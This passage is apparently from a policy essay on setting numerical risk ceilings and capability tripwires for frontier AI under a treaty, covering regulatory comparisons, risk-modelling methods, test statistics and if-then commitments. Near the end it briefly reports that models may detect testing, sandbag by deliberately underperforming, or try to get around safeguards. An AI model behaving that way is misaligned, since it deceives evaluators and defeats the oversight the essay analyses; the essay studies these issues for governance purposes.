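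Neither column is British policy. HSE warns that its figure may not be suitable even for a dam burst, and applying it to extinction extrapolates much further. HSE also says that effects such as irreversible harm to future generations have no generally agreed weights. The formula leaves these effects out, so it counts extinction only as 8.2 billion deaths.

Regulators set very different limits even for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats such an accident as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The table is therefore mainly useful for showing that any plausible extension of industrial rules to extinction gives a very low ceiling, though how low can't be determined by calculation alone.

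### Figures proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one of the few explicit figures in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the US regulator's goal for damage to a reactor's core, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. The same reasoning would give between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million if it started from the regulator's goal.

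Russell gave the meltdown figure per year but gave no period for extinction, which makes his conclusion hard to check. He says AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which fits a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Google's putting it at 10%. If 10% were the risk for a single year, it would be 10 million times even the looser limit. Spread over a century, it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which matches Russell's factor.

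Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. That would produce something like the first column of limits in the table, with a separate probability for each severity.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a looser ceiling, which allows at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example was meant to show how a limit can combine a described scenario with a numerical probability. It would be weak as an actual limit, since a 10% annual chance amounts to about a 65% chance of at least one such incident over ten years. It also sets no minimum for the damage, so an hour's power cut in a village would count the same as a national blackout.

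Campos and colleagues want regulators to eventually set full numerical limits, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that explicitly set its risk tolerance in either form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave one company's framework 0% on this point because the framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining it.

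Jackson and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, that defines catastrophic risk by reference to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require developers to keep the probability of such an event below any figure. Its death threshold is, by coincidence, almost the same as HSE's.

Surveys suggest that current risk is above what people would accept. A University of Queensland article (January 2026) argues that even the lowest expert estimates, around 2%, far exceed what the public will tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the chance of AI causing a catastrophe had already reached or passed the level they would accept to lead the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which is not a neutral party, supported that survey. Neither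 result establishes what number a treaty should use, but both make it less likely that governments could defend a ceiling in the percent range.

### Median, mean or upper bound

An honest estimate of a small probability covers a wide range. Suppose an assessor's central estimate of the annual risk from a model is 0.0001, but the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above 0.003. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the probability, describes this kind of uncertainty well. Its spread σ and its mean are:

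σ = ln(0.003 / 0.0001) / 1.645 ≈ 2.07

mean = 0.0001 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00085

Under a ceiling of 0.001, the result depends on which statistic the treaty uses:

| Statistic | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0001 | Pass |
| Mean | 0.00085 | Pass |
| 95th percentile | 0.003 | Fail |

The mean is more than eight times the median because the few high values pull it up. It is also the assessor's overall probability of harm, so a treaty that does not specify a statistic arguably refers to the mean. But the mean depends heavily on the part of the range the assessor knows least about. If the 95th percentile were 0.005 and the median stayed the same, the mean would rise to 0.0017 and the model would fail.

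Using the 95th percentile would stop this model even though the assessor thinks there is an 87% chance its risk is below the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, and think the margin of safety should be larger for more severe and irreversible harms. That is a reason to use an upper percentile for extinction risk.

Caputo and colleagues would use safety buffers that are larger where measurement is less reliable and in higher risk tiers. In this example, requiring the median to be at most one-thirtieth of the ceiling would have the same effect as using the 95th percentile.

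An upper percentile gives a developer a reason to fund research that narrows the range, but also to claim a narrow range without doing the research. If the same assessor reported a 95th percentile of 0.0009, the model would pass on all three statistics, and no single outcome could prove that the assessor had been overconfident.

### What testing can establish

Tests can put an upper bound on how often a safeguard fails, but only a rough one. Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and none succeeds. If the true chance of success is *p*, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

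*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed, and about 300 million to show that fewer than 1 in 100 million do. If one attempt succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7 / *n*, so they would need roughly 47,000 attempts to reach 1 in 10,000.

Automated testing can generate that many attempts fairly easily, but they are rarely independent. If 30,000 prompts are small variations on 100 ideas, the evidence may be closer to 100 trials, which supports a bound of only 3%. Real attackers also search for wordings that defeat the safeguard, and they can reuse and share any they find, whatever the average failure rate. Jackson and colleagues add that some models may detect when someone is testing them.

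Even a sound upper bound on how often a model fails to refuse dangerous requests does not establish an upper bound on deaths. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that received a million dangerous requests a year would answer about 100 of them, and the resulting harm would depend on who asked and what else they needed. Showing by direct testing that the annual risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, so anyone who wants such a figure has to calculate it from the probabilities of the steps that lead to one.

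### Calculating the path from a model to a disaster

Nuclear engineers also had few past disasters from which to estimate risk. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke severe accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the probabilities. Researchers have adapted this method to AI in several ways, which Jackson and colleagues compare in a 2026 paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts.

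In scenario-based estimation, analysts choose representative attacks and follow each from start to finish. Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out a six-step version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts first use historical records to estimate the harm that would occur without AI. They then ask experts how a model's score on a relevant test would change each part of the calculation. In a simplified example, 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, each attack has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $5 million in damage, so expected damage is $10 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to three per group and the chance of success to 2%, expected damage rises to $30 million, so the marginal risk is $20 million a year.

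Every input is uncertain, so the analysts give each one a range and run the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. They can then compare the ceiling with the share of runs in which the damage exceeds a chosen amount.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, measuring models' abilities with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Jackson and colleagues report that Barrett's team found AI increased risk across types of attack. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them work faster or allowed less skilled people to take part.

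Bayesian networks are better at showing how the parts of a problem depend on each other. Each box represents an uncertain fact, such as whether a model can find software flaws or whether a target has good defences, and arrows show which facts affect which. Assessors update the probabilities of these facts when they get new evidence. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a whole attack alone. They run a test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to about 47%.

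Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed using such networks to set risk thresholds in an earlier 2026 paper on AI-enabled cyber threats. Standard networks can't represent loops, such as defenders reacting to attackers who then change tactics. They also need many estimates, since a yes-or-no box with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities.

Dependence between the steps of an attack is important enough to justify some of that effort. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at others. For example, an attack might have five steps, and the AI model might be equally likely to be strong, with a 90% success rate at every step, or weak, with a 10% rate. The average rate is 50% a step, so assuming independence gives about a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is about 30%,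 because a strong model has a 59% chance of completing all five steps.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, describes a method in which assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible effects on society, and trace paths to harm forwards and backwards. This makes them less likely to overlook a danger because nobody thought to write a scenario about it. They then place the risk in a band instead of giving it an exact probability. If the band spans the ceiling, they can't tell whether the system complies.

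All three methods rely heavily on expert judgement, and few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have therefore asked language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues describe results that correlate closely with human estimates as promising, but say that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. A ceiling needs absolute accuracy, and estimates that were always ten times too low would still correlate perfectly with the true values.

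Many of these methods also give lower bounds on risk, but checking a ceiling requires an upper bound. If the modelled attacks account for a fifth of the true risk, and their total is just below the limit, the true risk is nearly five times the limit. Researchers also cannot check predictions of catastrophe against outcomes, whereas insurers can do this for floods. Researchers can, however, test individual steps in controlled experiments and check whether a result holds when the assumptions change.

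These methods may be more useful for choosing safeguards than for enforcing a ceiling. Damage estimates from two models of the same danger might differ tenfold even if the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both. That shared result is of some use in applying a rule like Britain's ALARP duty, but not in applying a fixed limit.

### Disagreement about the worst outcomes

Estimates of the gravest risks vary too much for averaging to help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety arguments were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may raise people's estimates, but people who are already worried may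 also be more likely to study them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the remaining years, 3% is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year. The paper puts LeCun's estimate below 0.01%, or less than about 1 in 740,000 a year over the same period.

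A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would fall between those figures, so the outcome would depend on which expert's estimate was used. The choice matters less under Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. The Metaculus figure is about 40,000 times that limit, and LeCun's estimate of "less than 0.01%" would not prove compliance either, because a risk below 0.01% could still be more than 100 times the limit.

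Some of these numbers may not be engineering estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An inspector could not treat that 10% as a measured failure rate.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also finds no expert agreement on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. It proposes the narrower question of how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. That question would be easier to study, although the answer would still depend on how capable the system was and whether it was trying to defeat the method.

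### What to use when numbers fail

For such cases, Caputo and colleagues recommend that risk managers define tiers with numbers where they can, as an X% chance of Y harm. If the nature of the risk prevents that, managers should define tiers by scenarios, and if scenarios don't work either, by capabilities.

According to the memo, cybersecurity is the best candidate for numerical ceilings. The field has established methods and a system for reporting incidents, and AI will probably be able to break into weakly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should provide data before large ones occur. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because its outcomes vary so widely. Damage to fundamental rights may be inherently unsuited to numerical measurement.

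For scenarios, the highest tier would represent the full harm, and lower tiers would represent partial forms of it. This would work for dangers that build up gradually, such as increasingly serious attacks on power grids, but it would give little warning of a danger that arrived all at once.

The fallback order is sensible for a company that manages many kinds of risk. It suits a treaty less well, because numbers would be most reliable for cyberattacks and least reliable for the catastrophes that make a treaty seem necessary. States might agree on a detailed numerical ceiling for financial damage but rely on verbal descriptions to limit the risk of extinction.

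The memo would have developers reassess a model's tier from before training until after release. A newly discovered way to defeat safeguards could move a model into a higher tier without any change to the model itself. Where there is a numerical limit, a developer could choose any safeguards that brought the risk down far enough to meet it. A regulator might still require certain safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights, whatever their cost. Caputo and colleagues think some extremely capable systems may be unacceptable with any safeguards if attackers can remove them.

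### Whether to set a limit despite all this

The best argument for a numerical limit is that society already accepts some level of risk whenever a company releases a powerful model. Koessler and colleagues want someone to state that level openly, and would prefer that governments choose it. A limit also connects risk estimates to decisions, so a company can't commission a risk study and then ignore worrying results.

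A limit is harder to enforce when developers can choose their own safeguards. An inspector can quickly check whether a developer has installed a required safeguard, but has to examine a whole risk model to decide whether alternative safeguards are equally safe. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators might have to produce their own estimates.

Some critics compare AI models to electricity, a general technology whose makers can't foresee every use. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts already limit responsibility for remote consequences, and that a ceiling can do the same. They think the case for a ceiling is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company between the developer and the victims can be held responsible.

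Choosing the level is partly a moral question because it depends on how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be when little is known. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need its own comparison of costs and benefits because no other industry offers similar benefits. They also explain that the British approach only appears contradictory, since regulators can consider an activity's benefits when they choose an upper limit and disregard them when they apply it. In a treaty, this would let governments argue about the benefits of AI once instead of every time a company wanted an exception.

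The most serious objection to a numerical ceiling in a treaty is that developers have an incentive to produce low estimates. If an attack has five steps and the developer's experts merely halve the probability of each, the final estimate is 32 times lower. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different outside assessor estimate each step. This makes the total harder to steer, but it doesn't help if all the assessors receive the same misleading evidence, and it makes links between the steps easier to miss.

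An international panel of scientists could review the estimates, but governments might put pressure on it too. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model, but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious findings. A government with a leading AI company would have a similar interest in a low risk estimate, and could defend it as a legitimate scientific opinion.

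For now, Koessler and colleagues would let ceilings inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use a ceiling this way fairly easily, but rival states would find it hard to enforce, because an estimate above the ceiling would not count as a violation. A treaty could instead require a government to take a specific action when an estimate exceeds the ceiling, such as notifying other governments or admitting outside testers. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar kinds of response for companies. Other states could then check whether the government had taken that action, even if they never agreed on the risk estimate.

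## Using capability tripwires in place of probability estimates

Governments that can't agree on how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe may still be able to agree on what the model can do. Under a capability tripwire, a developer whose model reaches a stated capability must have certain safeguards in place or stop work, and nobody has to calculate a probability at that point. Choosing the capability beforehand still requires an estimate of risk.

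### The parts of an if-then commitment

A developer that promises in advance to respect a tripwire makes an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through a detailed example about chemical and biological weapons.

In this example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare.

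The developer must then have two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Both are needed because anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that can't provide both must not deploy or even store the model.

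Because the ban covers storage, a company that discovers the capability only after training has finished already has a model it isn't allowed to keep. Karnofsky therefore expects a developer without adequate safeguards would have to pause when it saw warning signs, before any model reached the tripwire.

To find those signs, testers would ideally give novices the model, some basic equipment and instructions to build a weapon, then compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

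- Novices attempt laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use a harmless pathogen.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology, some of which testers can take from the expert's conversations.

Most of the tests in use in 2024 were question-and-answer tests, which are by far the cheapest kind. They are deliberately easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire. A good score is only weak evidence that a model is near it, because a model may know the answers and still be unable to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work.

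### From a 2023 proposal to company policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, with help from Karnofsky. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September of that year. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework among the policies of late 2023. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* recommended much the same procedure in 2023, under which companies should set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

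METR has since counted twelve developers with published policies. The early policies differed in how firmly they tied a dangerous capability to a required response. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could not deploy a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one that it still rated "critical". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case, which is closer to a promise to consider the problem than to an if-then commitment.

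The Seoul commitments of 2024 resemble a risk ceiling. Signatory companies promised to continue with a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below their thresholds. However, they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates, and they mostly did.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was political, because people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive could all support them. The commitments would soon require strong safeguards if the capabilities arrived next year, but little more than testing until then if they were decades away. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would give regulators a tested model to copy. Karnofsky has disclosed a marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so is not a neutral judge of this.

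### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire

Companies published their first tripwires without explaining how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing them. There must be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, and either a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon, and testers should be able to design an experiment around it.

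Another criterion is that the safeguards should be difficult to implement. If an easy measure removes a danger, developers should adopt it without waiting for a tripwire. Karnofsky also leaves out harms that society could contain after the first incidents. For example, a model skilled at fraud might do some damage, but banks would improve their fraud detection before the losses became catastrophic.

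Six candidates remained:

| Tripwire capability | How testers might check for it |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt a safe task of equal difficulty |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the top intelligence services | Security experts attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
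| Dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Testers compare the cost per changed vote with that of ordinary campaigning |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Analysts compare the pace of progress with that of 2022–2024 |

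Karnofsky calls the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice "limit evals". The United States ran a similar test with people instead of AI in the Nth Country Experiment. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily other countries might do it.

Several of these tripwires depend on the word "dramatically". Karnofsky suggests figures but describes them as examples for each organisation to adjust. A treaty would have to settle on one figure, or two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the tripwire.

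The six tripwires don't represent equal risks either. Karnofsky points out that a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, whereas the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost an estimated $10 billion, and he thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for the two hacking tripwires. These judgements, based on rough estimates and conversations with experts, may well be sensible, but they don't show that any tripwire keeps risk below a particular number.

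### Working backwards from a ceiling

Koessler and colleagues describe how to make that connection:

1. Choose a risk ceiling.
2. Model the paths from a capability to the harm, starting with a few important scenarios.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the ceiling.
4. Attach safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

Analysts can estimate risk by drawing on near misses and small incidents, extrapolating trends, and checking how much the estimate changes when they change an assumption. American nuclear regulators work similarly when they use their safety goals to decide whether power plants need a new requirement. The risk estimate influences the rule, which inspectors then enforce.

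Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely it was to do so. That can make a tripwire too strict, since attackers may be unable to get the model or society may have improved its defences.

A simple invented example shows how the procedure works. Suppose a treaty allows a model to add at most 0.001 to the probability of a catastrophic biological attack each year. Analysts expect two groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help. Let *u* be the amount by which the model's help raises each attempt's chance of success, and *s* the share of attempts in which safeguards block that help. Then:

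added risk ≈ 2*u*(1 − *s*)

Strictly, this is the expected number of extra successful attacks, but for numbers this small it is almost the same as the probability of at least one.

With no safeguards, the added risk reaches the ceiling when *u* is 0.0005, or one extra success in 2,000 attempts. If safeguards block the model's help in 90% of attempts, the added risk reaches the ceiling when *u* is 0.005, or one extra success in 200. The ceiling therefore gives two tripwires. A model that passes 0.0005 needs the safeguards, and one that passes 0.005 needs better safeguards or must be halted.

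| Rise in each attempt's chance of success (*u*) | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk if safeguards stop 90% | What the ceiling of 0.001 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 | Nothing further |
| 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | The safeguards |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.004 | Safeguards that stop at least 97.5%, or a halt |

Both tripwires depend on the assumption of two attempts a year. If there are actually 20, a model exactly at either tripwire adds a risk of 0.01, ten times the ceiling. Testing the model would not reveal this error, because the error is in the assumed number of attempts.

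Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would also consider expert judgement and engineering principles, such as having several independent layers of protection, when choosing a tripwire. A company might keep a tripwire even if an estimate suggests it is too lax, because the capability has large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. This is reasonable advice for a company with good intentions, but in a treaty it would give a government two excuses for leaving a lax tripwire in place.

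### Pairing the capability with the safeguard

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, make the role of safeguards more explicit by pairing two kinds of measurement. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's score on some set of tasks. A "key control indicator" is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how many conversations a month get past them. The risk ceiling and the level of the risk indicator together determine the minimum level the control indicator must reach. If the developer can't reach that minimum, development stops until it can.

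In the invented example, the risk indicator is meant to measure *u* and the control indicator *s*. Once a regulator has set the ceiling and knows one of these values, the formula gives the other. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards are available against the most serious risks, so in practice developers often have to take *s* as given and control risk by limiting what the model can do.

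The paper's own example, which it calls fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the developer must protect its weights to a specified security level so that the annual chance of a certain amount of economic damage stays below 1%. The text refers to damage "below $500M" but presumably means damage of at least that much, an error that would matter in a treaty.

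Measuring the safeguard as well as the capability improves on a plain tripwire. A plain tripwire may require "strong" protection against misuse, which a company can satisfy once, on the day of release. Suppose a model is exactly at the upper tripwire in the invented example, and users find a trick that reduces the share of blocked attempts from 90% to 80%. The added risk doubles, although the model's abilities haven't changed. A company monitoring the control indicator would know that it was no longer complying. If someone stole the weights, the safeguards would block none of the thief's attempts, so Campos and colleagues want separate indicators for theft and misuse.

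They also want a third set of indicators, for evidence that a model will not cause harm of its own accord. They expected such evidence to become necessary once models were capable of serious harm. As of early 2025, they knew of no method that could strongly guarantee this for large language models. Without such a method, nobody can give *s* a value for a model that might itself be trying to get around the safeguards.

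### What a benchmark score reveals about risk

The pairing also assumes that experts can translate a score into a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Those tasks would make up the test, so a pass would have an agreed meaning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to each part of an attack.

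*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how wide the range of results can be. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Barrett and colleagues compared the best models of the time with hypothetical models with top scores on both hacking benchmarks. They used language models in place of experts.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
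|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of the time | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Models at the top of both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The central estimate of total risk is nearly twice as high for models at the top of the benchmarks as for the models of the time. But for the models of the time, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. A ceiling of $150 million would fall between the two central estimates and well inside both ranges, so one couldn't tell from this evidence which score should be the tripwire. The benchmarks also miss some of what determines the damage. Barrett and colleagues note that the size of a ransom payment probably has little to do with either score.

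### Why real tripwires rest on judgement

Experiments with people measure a model's effect more directly than benchmarks do, but detecting small effects requires very large ones. In the invented example, if 1% of novices would succeed without the model, the upper tripwire would be a rise to 1.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, needs about 7,700 people in each group. If every participant received the $50,000 that Karnofsky imagines a malicious novice having, the trial would cost about $770 million. Detecting the lower tripwire, a rise from 1% to 1.05%, would require about 640,000 people in each group.

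A more realistic trial with 200 people in each group could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 6%. A model with that effect would add ten times the permitted risk even if safeguards stopped 90% of attempts.

Testers can get more from a small trial by studying one difficult step. If 30% of novices can complete the step unaided, about 350 people in each group are enough to detect a rise to 40%. Someone then has to estimate how that rise affects the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the model helps with that step alone, the chance rises from 1% to about 1.3%, which is below the upper tripwire. If it helps just as much with one other step, the chance rises to about 1.8%, which is above it. The trial result would be the same in both cases, so the decision depends on expert judgment about the untested step.

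Another option is to set the tripwire at a rise large enough for a test to detect. A test with about 100 people in each group could detect a rise from 1% to 10%, the figure Karnofsky gives as an example of a substantial chance. But a tripwire at 10% is far looser than the ceiling in the invented example. A model just below the tripwire would need no safeguards, and two attempts a year would then produce about 0.18 extra successful attacks, 180 times the limit. To meet the ceiling, a model that reached the tripwire would need safeguards that stopped more than 99.4% of attempts.

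These figures depend on invented inputs, and a higher ceiling or fewer attackers would make the gap smaller. But regulators set low ceilings for disasters, and trials can detect only large effects. Tripwires that use phrases such as "substantial chance" rely on expert opinion to cover the difference. Karnofsky accepts this and expects judgement calls about likelihood and acceptable risk to play a large part in any commitment, however much the research improves.

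### Safety margins and early-warning levels

Because tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to build, most designs add a safety margin. In the simplest version, the developer acts when tests suggest a capability is near. Other designs create a separate warning level. A METR template for developers that aren't yet at the forefront starts with tests of general ability that take little effort to run. It then sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones, with an early-warning procedure and a halt.

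China has a prominent example. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies a framework that the laboratory developed with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable outcomes, which gives three zones:

| Zone | What the developer must do |
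|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards have reduced the risk enough |

The red line here is a tripwire, not a prohibition, because better safeguards can end the suspension. The yellow line changes what a developer may do, so it is a lower tripwire as well as an alarm.

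The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion.

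A treaty would have to provide for inconclusive test results. If the duty to add safeguards begins when tests show a capability, a developer with an inconclusive result can carry on without adding them. If the duty begins when tests can no longer rule the capability out, the same result would put most of the models concerned under tighter control. The second wording suits irreversible harms better, and it gives developers a reason to pay for more informative tests.

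These results are also old for this field. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that risk indices on a separate monitoring platform, run by Concordia AI, had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform's scores are a different measure from the yellow and red lines of 2025, but the speed of the change is a good reason for wide margins.

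The margin between the warning level and the tripwire should depend on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a model's effect on an attacker's chances doubles every four months and the developer needs a year to build adequate safeguards. The effect will double three times before they are ready, so the warning level has to be at one-eighth of the tripwire. Progress also comes in jumps. If a new model could have four times the effect of the last one, a warning level at half the tripwire is too high, because the new model might pass both at once. Campos and colleagues would therefore repeat the tests whenever the effective computation used in training has grown by a set proportion, and also at fixed intervals, since developers keep improving models after training.

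With a wide margin, some models will trigger expensive safeguards years before they could do serious harm, or without ever becoming able to. The British nuclear regulator's warning about very pessimistic assumptions applies here too. If nearly every new model falls in the warning zone, the zone no longer helps anyone decide which models need attention.

### How well a capability stands in for risk

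How much harm a model does depends on more than its abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of laboratories that make DNA to order. If they screened their customers well enough, a terrorist might be unable to build a biological weapon even with expert advice from a model. In that case, a tripwire set at the ability to give such advice would hold back a model that posed little danger.

Defenders of tripwires reply that a capability is much easier to evaluate than a risk. Koessler and colleagues would use the two together, so that risk estimates can show when a tripwire was badly placed or has become outdated. Campos and colleagues would have developers monitor signs from outside the company, such as rising criminal use of language models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory examines the setting in which a model is used and the kind of attacker involved, as well as what the model can do. These are good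 answers if somebody has a duty to move the tripwire when the facts change. Like Britain's exposure limits for workplace chemicals, a tripwire is easy to enforce because it depends on only one measurement, but this also means it can be wrong for years while everyone complies with it.

Passing even the hardest test does not prove that a model is dangerous. The model may have memorised similar problems from its training data, or it may help a supervised volunteer in a laboratory but not a criminal working alone. Karnofsky concedes that there will always be a gap between tests and real attacks. The argument for acting anyway is that once a model has passed the hardest practical test, no further test can provide reassurance, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the capability is real and act on it. That seems right where a mistake could kill millions of people. It is harder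 to defend for a tripwire such as cheaper persuasion, where the damage is difficult to define and the safeguards might keep a useful model from the public.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. The model may do much better with different instructions, further training or extra tools, and some of these improvements may not exist until after its release. A model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Shanghai AI Laboratory included tests for this. Even fairly reliable testing leaves a considerable chance of a mistake when many developers are building models. If five models reach a tripwire in a year and testers have an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch all five is about 33%.

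The usual remedy is to make testers work as hard as an attacker would. Campos and colleagues also want testers to document their methods and independent outsiders to run their own tests. Together with a safety margin, these measures should catch many of the abilities that a quick test would miss, but Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Anyone who believes the danger is enormous and imminent will find the remaining uncertainty unacceptable, which is one reason for placing a prohibition above the tripwires.

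Some dangers don't suit a tripwire. If-then commitments work best against a small number of distinct, preventable catastrophes. Karnofsky thinks it may be better to handle harm that accumulates through many small incidents by noticing it and reacting. People also can't set a tripwire for a danger that nobody has imagined. Safeguards against known threats partly address this problem because they can protect against other threats too. A thief who can't obtain a model's weights, for example, can't use them for an unforeseen purpose. Companies can also look for unexpected dangers through open-ended testing, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives them credit if any new danger they find this way leads them to revise their models of risk.

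A company that stops at a tripwire may lose its lead to one that doesn't, so Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" releasing a company if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. A treaty that covered every leading developer would remove most of the justification for such a clause, but if it left out a major AI power, its members would probably insist on something similar.

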